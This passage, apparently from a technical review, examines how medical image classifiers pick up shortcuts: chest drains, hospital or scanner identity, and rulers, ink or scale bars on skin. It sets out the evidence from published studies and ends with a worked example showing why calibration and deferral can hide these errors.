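### Recent tests of other products

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID, a product in hospital use, on supine radiographs from the University of Tokyo Hospital. They used CT to establish which sides of the chest contained a pneumothorax. The software detected 76 of the 114 affected sides. A chest drain was present in 34 of the 76 it detected and 16 of the 38 it missed, which works out at a sensitivity of 68% with a drain and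 66% without.

Pneumothorax size affected sensitivity far more than the presence of a chest drain. After adjustment for repeated images of the same patient, sensitivity was 97% for air pockets deeper than 35 mm and 45% for smaller ones. The near-equal results with and without a drain are encouraging, but with so few cases the true difference could be 15 percentage points or more. The study also excluded 22 cases in which doctors had inserted a drain between the CT scan and the radiograph. This was necessary to measure size fairly, but it removed patients whose pneumothorax was serious enough to need prompt treatment.

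Regulatory documents are less specific about drains. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared CXRDetectAI, which flags radiographs with a suspected pneumothorax so that they can be read sooner. The company's summary (FDA, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 on 839 radiographs, 190 of them with a pneumothorax. It breaks the results down by age, sex, scanner manufacturer and the presence of any medical device, but doesn't separate chest drains from other devices.

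The device figures still allow a partial check. The published percentages imply that 134 of the 190 patients with a pneumothorax had a device, as did 87 of the 649 patients without a pneumothorax. The software found 132 of the 134 pneumothoraces with a device and 53 of the 56 without, so it can recognise the disease when no device is present. However, 167 of the 190 pneumothoraces were at least 3 cm across, and so relatively easy to see. The false alarm rate was about 10% with a device and 2% without. The company attributes the extra false alarms to the circumstances in which the images were taken and to overlapping features, but partial reliance on drains would also produce them.

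## Pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers that recognise the hospital

Some shortcuts come from the way a hospital takes and stores its images, which makes them harder for a radiologist to see than a shortcut such as a chest drain. If a disease is more common among patients at one hospital than another, a classifier can score higher by identifying which hospital each image came from.

### How an image reveals its origin

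Some of the traces are visible, such as the small metal marker that radiographers place at the edge of the image to show the patient's left or right side. The marker's style and position vary between hospitals, as does the text on the image. Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and the patient's position affects where the shoulders appear and how bright the borders are. Other traces, such as differences in contrast or file compression, are hard for a person to notice.

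For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which of three US hospital systems had produced a chest radiograph. It was right for 99.95% of test images from the NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 95.6% from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The metal markers strongly influenced its predictions but were not necessary. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, although a region's features also carry some information from its surroundings.

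Removing the obvious clues to an X-ray's source makes little difference. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 images from each of four public collections, NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They cropped the images around the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where markers usually sit. A network still identified the right collection 99.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With everything except the heart, lungs and nearby vessels erased, accuracy was 99.0%. Even when they shuffled all the pixels of the cropped images, leaving only the mix of grey levels, the network had an F1 score of 0.63, against about 0.25 for guessing.

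Some of these differences may come from the patients rather than the equipment. For example, the lungs filled a larger share of the image in PadChest than in the other three collections. The experiment also shows only that the information is available, and a network trained to find disease might ignore it.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia classifiers ignore which hospital an image came from, using 112,120 radiographs from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana (158,323 in total). Pneumonia was labelled in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers attribute the high figure at Mount Sinai partly to sicker patients, since most of its images were portable scans of inpatients. Their labelling software was also more liberal there, and counted an image as positive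 even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

They trained reproductions of CheXNet on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used Indiana as the external hospital system. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
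| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Models trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their results in Indiana did not differ significantly from those at the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The model trained on both hospitals has the highest AUROC in the table, 0.931, but it was hardly better than the single-hospital models when tested on Mount Sinai patients alone, and no better on NIH patients alone. Its advantage appears only when the two sets of patients are mixed, because it can then use the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the hospitals. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, would achieve an AUROC of 0.861.

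That figure follows from the definition of AUROC. Let a be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other images that do. A random pneumonia case outranks a random image without pneumonia when the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, and the two tie when they come from the same hospital. Counting ties as half gives

AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2

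In the pooled test set, a was about 0.92 and b about 0.20, which gives 0.86.

The same shares show that the 0.931 depends heavily on comparisons between hospitals. About three quarters of all pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Within each hospital, the model ordered only 73% to 81% of pairs correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ordered at least 97% of the mixed pairs correctly. Pneumonia was no easier to see in those pairs, so the model probably gave Mount Sinai images higher scores as a group.

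The model's AUROC in Indiana was 0.815, significantly below the 0.931 it achieved on the internal test. This was still higher than either single-hospital model scored in Indiana, so pooling the data did not visibly harm performance there. But pooling made the internal test misleading, and a hospital that bought the model because of that result would have expected better performance than it got.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when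 they looked through the images by hand after the experiment.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The comparisons so far are correlational, since the three hospital systems differ in many ways besides prevalence. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two larger hospitals. Each group had an overall prevalence of 5%, equal for men and women, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. They then trained a new model on each group. The table's column for sorting by hospital shows the result of applying the formula above to the chosen prevalences.

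| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC from sorting by hospital | Model's AUROC, both hospitals | Model's AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia prevalence was equal across the hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test data. When prevalence differed, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The internal score rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so clearer images or better labels at one hospital cannot explain the rise. Since the researchers set the prevalence themselves, this is good evidence that the imbalance inflated the internal scores.

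The evidence that it also made the models worse elsewhere is weaker. With 39 pneumonia cases, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819). In the most extreme groups, nearly all the pneumonia examples also came from one hospital, which could make a model perform worse at other hospitals even if it learned no shortcut.

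### COVID-19 images from one source, healthy images from another

This imbalance was complete in many early COVID-19 datasets. In the spring of 2020 there were few public radiographs of infected patients, and most researchers used a collection that Cohen and colleagues had assembled from journal figures and websites. They took images of patients without COVID-19 from older collections such as the NIH's. Every positive image then came from one source and every negative image from another, so a network could classify every image correctly by recognising its source. Some teams used radiographs of children for comparison, so a network could pick out the COVID-19 images by recognising adult chests.

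In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested how well such a network could perform with the disease hidden. They covered the centre of each image with a black square that hid most of the lungs, then trained a network to tell four collections apart. The AUROC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections and 0.999 for some.

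They then trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, and took the negative test images from a collection left out of training. The AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The lowest values, which are worse than chance, came when the left-out collection consisted of children's radiographs. These looked unlike any negative image in the training data, and the networks tended to classify them as COVID-19. Because the lungs were still covered, the experiment does not measure how well a network could detect COVID-19 from a whole image, but it does show that high scores on the mixed datasets need not depend on the lungs.

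### How DeGrave and colleagues found the shortcuts

In the most thorough study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used whole images and built two datasets. The first followed common practice, combining 408 COVID-19 radiographs from the Cohen collection with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second, meant to be fairer, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative radiographs from the same region of Spain, though the negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

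The researchers could not test the published models directly because other teams had mostly released instructions rather than trained networks. Instead, as DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a representative model and many variants of it. They trained these on each dataset in turn and tested them on both.

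The models' AUROC was above 0.99 for both datasets when they were tested on new images from their training sources. When they were tested on the other dataset, it fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Chance is 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing, and the supposedly fairer Spanish dataset did little to prevent this.

A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler networks did not close the gap. Differences in labelling could also have explained it, because images in journal figures probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

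To find out what the models were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained another kind of network to redraw negative images to look positive, and positive images to look negative. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but also the side markers and the brightness of the image borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class.

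Neither method proves that one particular cue matters, so the researchers also edited images by hand. Swapping the side markers of one positive and one negative radiograph raised the negative image's raw score by 13.85, enough to turn a predicted probability of 0.1% into 99.9%. The positive image's raw score fell by 5.63, enough to turn 99% into 26%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, raised the raw score by 6.57. These are individual examples, so they don't show how large the effect is on average.

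### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Testing a model on images from an external hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that some likely cues carried over between their two datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from either dataset. In both datasets, patients were also positioned differently in positive and negative images. A model that used these cues would keep some of its accuracy in the external test without detecting any disease.

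The researchers therefore conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure the share directly. About half of the performance disappeared, and at least some of the remainder could have come from other cues that work in both places.

Zech and colleagues had similarly warned that a model that associates portable scans with pneumonia might do well at every hospital in a large trial, because hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients. The model would add little for a doctor who already knows the patient is too ill to leave the ward. Chest drains raise the same problem, because most hospitals use them.

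A model can also score poorly at an external hospital without having used a shortcut, because hospitals differ in how severe their cases are and how they label them. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels could even score higher on an external set with clean labels. External testing is most informative when researchers also vary the suspected cue, as in the marker swaps, or compare patients who share it.

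Better data collection can remove some cues in advance. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images. This would break the link between hospital and disease, but not the link between department and disease within Mount Sinai.

### Reviews, re-analyses and use on patients

The flawed datasets were part of a wider problem. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for studies from January to early October 2020 that described COVID-19 models based on chest radiographs or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, judged 415 relevant from titles and abstracts, and kept 61 after checking their quality. They concluded that none of the models in those 61 papers was of potential clinical use.

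Of those 61 papers, 45 had a high risk of bias in how they chose patients, often because the images came from public collections that anyone could contribute to or because the comparison patients were much younger. Only 13 reported an external test, and in one of these the supposedly external dataset contained the training images. The verdict covers poor reporting and small samples as well as shortcuts, so it does not mean that all 61 models had learned to recognise the source.

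Later work suggests that mixing data sources is an important cause. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of cue. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

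The images a network is first trained on may also matter. Most COVID-19 networks, including those of DeGrave and colleagues, were first trained on everyday photographs. Haynes found that networks first trained on other chest radiographs lost less accuracy from one dataset to another and relied less on areas outside the lungs.

Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues (2023) examined 19 COVID-19 collections in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* and reported problems that included careless mixing of several datasets. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, still warns about poorly documented "remix" datasets and notes that they are not unique to COVID-19.

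There is little evidence that doctors relied on these models. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, though he acknowledged that complete information was unavailable.

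### Hip fractures and the scanner

The same problem occurs outside the chest. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured it by comparing similar patients. The study used 23,557 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai, about 3% of them with a fracture. From the image alone, its classifiers could tell the two most common scanner models apart perfectly (AUROC 1.00). They predicted whether a doctor had ordered the scan as a priority (0.79) about as well as they predicted the fracture itself (0.78).

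Facts about how the hospital handled the patient, such as the scanner used and the priority of the order, predicted fractures better than the image did. A model that used only these facts had an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. This makes sense because a doctor who suspects a fracture may order the scan more urgently or send the patient to a different department.

The researchers tested whether the image model relied on such information by keeping all 207 fracture images in the test set and varying the comparison images without fractures. The more closely the comparison patients resembled the fracture patients, the less anything other than the fracture could help the model tell them apart.

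| How the researchers chose the comparison images | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, priority and other hospital factors | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than chance. A check limited to age and sex would have missed the problem almost entirely.

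However, the model was weak. It learned from only 572 fracture images, at a resolution of 299 × 299 pixels. The researchers also compressed each image's features into ten numbers, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A faint fracture line was unlikely to remain detectable at that resolution and level of compression.

A stronger hip-fracture model from Adelaide, built by Gale and colleagues, did not fail in the same way. Its AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching. The model located the hip joint, cropped the image around it and examined the joint at a much higher resolution. It also had more fractures to learn from, and all its patients came from emergency departments. Any of these differences could explain the result. The Adelaide data also included fewer hospital factors, so the matching was less strict.

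A model that depends on patient and hospital information can still be accurate, but it is harder for a doctor to use. The doctor already knows that the patient fell and that the scan was urgent, and may treat the model's score as independent evidence when it partly reflects those facts. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's details as if the two were unrelated, which gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap.

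## Skin cancer classifiers, rulers and ink marks

A doctor's suspicion can leave indirect traces in a radiograph, through the choice of scanner or the priority of the order. In a photograph of skin, the trace can be a ruler or an ink mark next to the lesion. Melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, is usually more than 6 mm across, so doctors have a reason to measure a spot that worries them. A surgeon who plans to remove the spot may first mark it with gentian violet, a surgical ink. Doctors are less likely to measure or mark moles that don't worry them.

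The strength of this clue depends on how the photographers work. A ruler multiplies the odds that a lesion is malignant by

(share of malignant lesions photographed with a ruler) / (share of benign lesions photographed with a ruler)

If doctors included a ruler in photos of 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles, a ruler in the picture would triple the odds of melanoma. At a clinic where staff include a ruler in every photo, its presence doesn't change the odds. A network that had learned to triple the odds whenever a ruler appears would overestimate the risk of melanoma for every lesion there.

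### Where the ruler story comes from

The best-known example is a Stanford network trained on, according to The Daily Beast, 129,000 images of benign and malignant lesions. Sebastian Thrun, one of its developers, told Fortune (2017) that it did as well as a human dermatologist. The ruler story is usually traced to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary responding to two letters about the promise and pitfalls of such tools. The developers wrote that their network seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when the image contained a ruler, and explained that rulers were more common beside malignant lesions in their data. Novoa, a physician on the team, also used the ruler as an example of dataset bias in an interview with Dermatology Times.

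This was a passing observation, not an experiment. The developers did not report how many training images contained a ruler, how much a ruler raised the score, or whether the network missed more cancers when there was no ruler. They also did not compare images of the same lesion with and without a ruler. Popular retellings often describe the network as a "ruler detector", which goes well beyond the evidence. A network can give some weight to a ruler and still get most of its accuracy from the lesion.

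### The same moles with and without ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) later ran the missing experiment, with ink and a different classifier, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. The classifier was a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, marked the skin around them with gentian violet and photographed them again. They then cropped the marked images by hand to remove the ink.

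| Images | Melanomas found (of 23) | Sensitivity | False alarms (of 107 moles) | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 95.7% | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 23 | 100% | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 100% | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the network's melanoma probabilities enough to more than triple the number of false alarms. Because each lesion served as its own comparison, differences between patients cannot explain the change. Saliency maps also highlighted the ink.

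AUROC fell much less than specificity, partly because every lesion in the marked set had ink, and a similar rise in all the scores hardly changes their order. In a clinic, only some lesions have ink, so a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and AUROC could be lower than 0.922.

The results give less reason to worry about the opposite error, in which a network misses a melanoma because it is unmarked. The classifier found 22 of the 23 unmarked melanomas, although with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 79%. In the chest drain studies, by contrast, several models did much worse on pneumothoraces without a drain.

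Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, but did not show this. The cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the original unmarked images, so cropping must have done more than remove ink. It may have helped by removing other distracting features or by making the lesion fill more of the frame.

### Six scale bars

A scale bar is the digital counterpart of a ruler, and researchers can add one to an image without changing anything else. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) separately superimposed six scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. Including the unaltered controls, this made 910 images. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images.

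The product does well in ordinary comparisons. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a 100-case test in which the product had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 76.7%, comparable to the results of most of the 96 dermatologists who took part.

Without a scale bar, the software had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9% on the 130 lesions. None of the six scale bars changed sensitivity significantly, but four lowered specificity significantly, to between 0% and 43.9%. With the bar that lowered it to 0%, the software called all 107 harmless moles malignant. Sensitivity never exceeded 95.7% with any of the bars, so the software also missed at least one melanoma with this one.

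Only two of the bars significantly lowered AUROC. The worse of the two reduced it to 0.520, which is so close to chance that no operating threshold could restore the lost accuracy. Where specificity fell sharply but AUROC changed little, a higher threshold could restore much of the lost accuracy, provided that every image contained the same bar.

Two of the six scale bars did not significantly reduce specificity, so the effect depends on the bar's design as well as its presence. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for the software unless developers have taken specific measures to prevent this effect.

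These experiments show how an added object can change a lesion's score, but not how many patients this affects, because the researchers added the objects to every lesion. Estimating that number requires images from ordinary practice. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, evaluated a commercial classifier in Australian primary care clinics on lesions that doctors already found suspicious. A study in such a setting can measure the effect of rulers and ink only if someone records which images contain them.

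### Classifying a lesion that is covered up

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, instead removed the lesion and kept its surroundings. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, the main public collection of skin lesions, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They first blacked out the lesion but kept its outline, then hid the outline behind a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to cover about 70% of the image, which also hid the size of most lesions. At each step, they trained a new network and tested it on images altered in the same way.

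In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the steps after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Visible part of the image | ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas | ISIC, surroundings replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| Skin and lesion outline | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
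| Skin around a rectangle | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Skin around a large rectangle | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 |

With the lesion fully covered, the networks still scored well above chance. When the researchers blacked out the whole image as a check, the AUROC fell to chance level, 0.50. The result also carried over from ISIC to the Atlas, which suggests the two collections share some misleading cues.

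In the last column, the lesion is covered and the surroundings are replaced, so little remains except the position and size of the rectangle, which still varied for large or off-centre lesions. The AUROC was still 0.598. The rise to 0.711 comes from the surrounding skin and anything else in the picture. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, questioned the use of rectangular masks because the shape of a lesion is crucial to its diagnosis.

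Bissoto and colleagues note that their networks, given images with the lesion hidden, outperformed 157 German dermatologists who could see the lesion and had an AUROC of 0.67. The comparison is weak because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and had not trained on thousands of pictures from the same source.

Like the COVID-19 experiment with the covered lungs, this test does not show how much a network relies on outside cues when it can see the disease. The top row is more relevant to that question. Replacing the surroundings there lowered the AUROC by only about 0.05, and some of that drop may come from removing the skin around the lesion, which can provide real context for a diagnosis.

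Two other results from 2019 are more worrying. Covering the lesion made little difference to the score for the Atlas lesions hardest to diagnose, so the networks had probably learned few real signs of disease for those cases. The researchers also gave a network both the image and hand-drawn maps of the patterns dermatologists look for, but its performance did not improve.

### Are rulers and ink the cause?

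For the 2020 study, Bissoto and colleagues labelled all 3,466 images by hand for seven possible cues: rulers, ink, hair, dark corners, patches stuck to the skin, and the bubbles and borders of the gel used in dermoscopy. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. Many weak cues might add up to a strong one, but the researchers think the main cues are more likely to be subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see.

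The networks could detect rulers and ink. Separate classifiers trained to find them had AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.978, respectively, and still scored 0.881 and 0.814 with 90% of the image covered.

To test the effect of a strong link, the researchers built a "trap set" in which objects associated with malignant lesions in the training images were associated with benign lesions in the test images, or the reverse. The AUROC fell to 0.526 for one type of network and 0.447 for another, and a training method designed to remove the bias helped little. Networks will use these objects when they predict the diagnosis well enough in the training data, but the link in the trap set was much stronger than in the original collections.

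Some evidence also suggests that networks rely less on these objects in ordinary images. Judging by which images it treated as similar, a normally trained network seemed to respond to oval outlines rather than simply grouping images with ink or dark corners. These outlines could come from a dark corner, a gel bubble, an ink mark or the edge of a large lesion. This is a visual impression from a few selected examples, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled tests. It also concerns a different network from the commercial ones, which had their own training images.

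Hand-labelling takes a lot of work, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe it as often infeasible. This limits the correction methods that depend on hand-labelling.

### Rare melanomas and unfamiliar lesions

Skin classifiers also fail on subgroups when the image contains no misleading object. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2020), in *Melanoma recognition by a deep learning convolutional neural network*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro on six curated sets, each with 30 melanomas of one type or body site and 100 benign lesions that resembled them. On the three sets covering superficial spreading, nodular and lentigo maligna melanomas, sensitivity was about 93% or higher and AUROC was above 0.92. The other three sets came from less typical sites.

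| Site | Melanomas found (of 30) | False alarms (of 100) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palms and soles (acral) | 25 | 9 | 0.928 |
| Mucous membranes | 28 | 62 | 0.754 |
| Under a nail | 16 | 32 | 0.621 |

The software missed 14 of the 30 melanomas under a nail, a sensitivity of 53%. With 30 cases the estimate is rough, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only about 70%. Each set had its own benign lesions, so some of the differences between sets reflect how hard those lesions were to tell from melanoma. Winkler and colleagues expect that training on more images of nails and mucous membranes would help, which would fit low prevalence as a cause, but they did not test this.

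The lower sensitivity on palms and soles matters particularly for Asian patients. Acral melanoma is the most common type of melanoma among them and is often diagnosed late, according to *Acral melanoma detection using a convolutional neural network for dermoscopy images* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018).

In the extreme case, a type of lesion is missing from the training data. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, withheld two kinds of keratosis, a rough or scaly growth, from training. They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted cases averaged over all possible acceptance rates. It was 49.3% on the withheld lesions and 0.5% on familiar ones. Some of the benign growths had the same rough surface and irregular shape as the malignant lesions in the training data.

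### Dark skin

A product can be in routine use without enough data to show whether it works on dark skin. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports results for DERM, a skin cancer classifier used at two sites. DERM assessed 159 lesions in patients with the two darkest of the six standard skin types. Of the 94 lesions with a final diagnosis, only two were cancers: a basal cell carcinoma and an early carcinoma confined to the outer layer of the skin.

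DERM correctly referred both cases, but a result based on two cases is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 16%, and neither was a melanoma. Specificity was 44.3% among the 88 lesions confirmed as benign. Across all patients, it was 41% to 49% for one version of DERM and 70% to 73% for a newer one, so the figure for dark skin could be typical or much worse than average, depending on which version assessed those lesions.

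## Why a shortcut produces confident errors

A model that relies on a shortcut can be perfectly calibrated overall and still make confident errors. The invented example below uses numbers simple enough to check by hand.

### A model that detects only drains

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 chest radiographs show a pneumothorax. A drain appears in 80% of the images with a pneumothorax and in 2% of the others. (In the real NIH test set, about 63% of pneumothorax cases had a drain.) Suppose also that a model trained on these images has learned to detect drains perfectly but nothing about lungs, so it can give only two probabilities, one for images with a drain and one for images without. Training pushes each probability towards the frequency of pneumothorax among those images.

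| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Probability of pneumothorax | Model's call | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 800 | 180 | 800/980 = 0.816 | Pneumothorax | 81.6% |
| No drain | 200 | 8,820 | 200/9,020 = 0.022 | Normal | 97.8% |

Both probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.89, by the same formula as for sorting patients by hospital. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies 96.2% of the images correctly.

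It also classifies all 200 untreated pneumothoraces as normal, each with 97.8% confidence. That figure is correct for the 9,020 images without a drain as a group, since 97.8% of them show no pneumothorax. The model has no information to distinguish the 200 from the other 8,820.

Deferral makes the problem harder to notice. If the system defers every case with confidence below 90%, the radiologist receives the 980 images with a drain, 800 of them from patients whose pneumothorax a doctor has already treated. The system accepts the remaining 9,020 predictions, including all 200 missed cases. The error rate among accepted cases is 2.2%, down from 3.8% overall, because deferral removed the 180 false alarms. The failure-detection AUROC is 0.70, well above chance. A hospital that looked only at these figures would conclude that deferral was working.

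Raising the cut-off does not help, because it would have to exceed 97.8% to defer any untreated patient, and the system would then defer every image.

### Adding a weak sign in the lung

Real classifiers usually learn some signs of disease as well as the shortcut. Suppose the model also detects the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung. It finds this line in 60% of images with a pneumothorax and, mistakenly, in 10% of images without one. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it finds the line equally often with and without a drain.

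| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Probability of pneumothorax | Confidence in the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, line | 480 | 18 | 0.964 | 96.4% |
| Drain, no line | 320 | 162 | 0.664 | 66.4% |
| No drain, line | 120 | 882 | 0.120 | 88.0% |
| No drain, no line | 80 | 7,938 | 0.010 | 99.0% |

The change in confidence scores raises the AUROC to 0.94, but the model's classifications at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. It still labels every image with a drain as pneumothorax and every image without one as normal.

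With the cut-off at 90%, the system now defers the 1,484 images in the two middle rows, including 120 of the 200 untreated pneumothoraces. It accepts the other 80 (40%) as normal with 99% confidence. Treated patients still come first in the queue, so if the radiologist had time for only the 482 least confident cases, all 482 would be patients with a drain.

The shortcut causes only part of the high confidence. A model that used the line and ignored drains would give a probability of pneumothorax of 0.40 when it found the line and 0.047 when it did not. The absence of a drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2. For an untreated patient with a visible line, this lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.12 and raises the confidence in the wrong answer from 60% to 88%. For an untreated patient without a visible line, the confidence would be 95% even without the shortcut,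 because the disease is uncommon and the line is often missing. Removing the shortcut would therefore help much more when the line is visible.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

At best, a confidence score reflects the probability of disease given the features the model uses, averaged over the mix of patients in the training data. Among all the images that receive a probability p, let w_g be the share that comes from patient group g, and r_g the frequency of disease in that share. Overall calibration requires only that

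p = w_1 × r_1 + w_2 × r_2 + … + w_G × r_G

The frequencies in individual subgroups can be far from p as long as their weighted average equals p. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,020 images without a drain come from the emergency department, and that 100 of those show a pneumothorax. The drain-only model gives all 1,000 images a probability of 2.2%, although the true frequency among them is 10%. Among the other 8,020 images, the frequency is about 1.2%. The two errors cancel, so a calibration plot for the whole hospital doesn't reveal them.

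Separate calibration plots for images with and without drains would not reveal the problem either, because the drain-only model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Calibration plots can expose a shortcut if they group patients by something the model does not use, such as the department in this example. Measuring sensitivity separately is a more direct check, since it is 100% for cases with a drain and 0% for cases without one.

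Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies, cannot fix the model. A single adjustment changes the scores of all 9,020 images without a drain by the same amount. More generally, Bernhardt and colleagues point out that rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect error detection.

### Deferral on real chest radiographs

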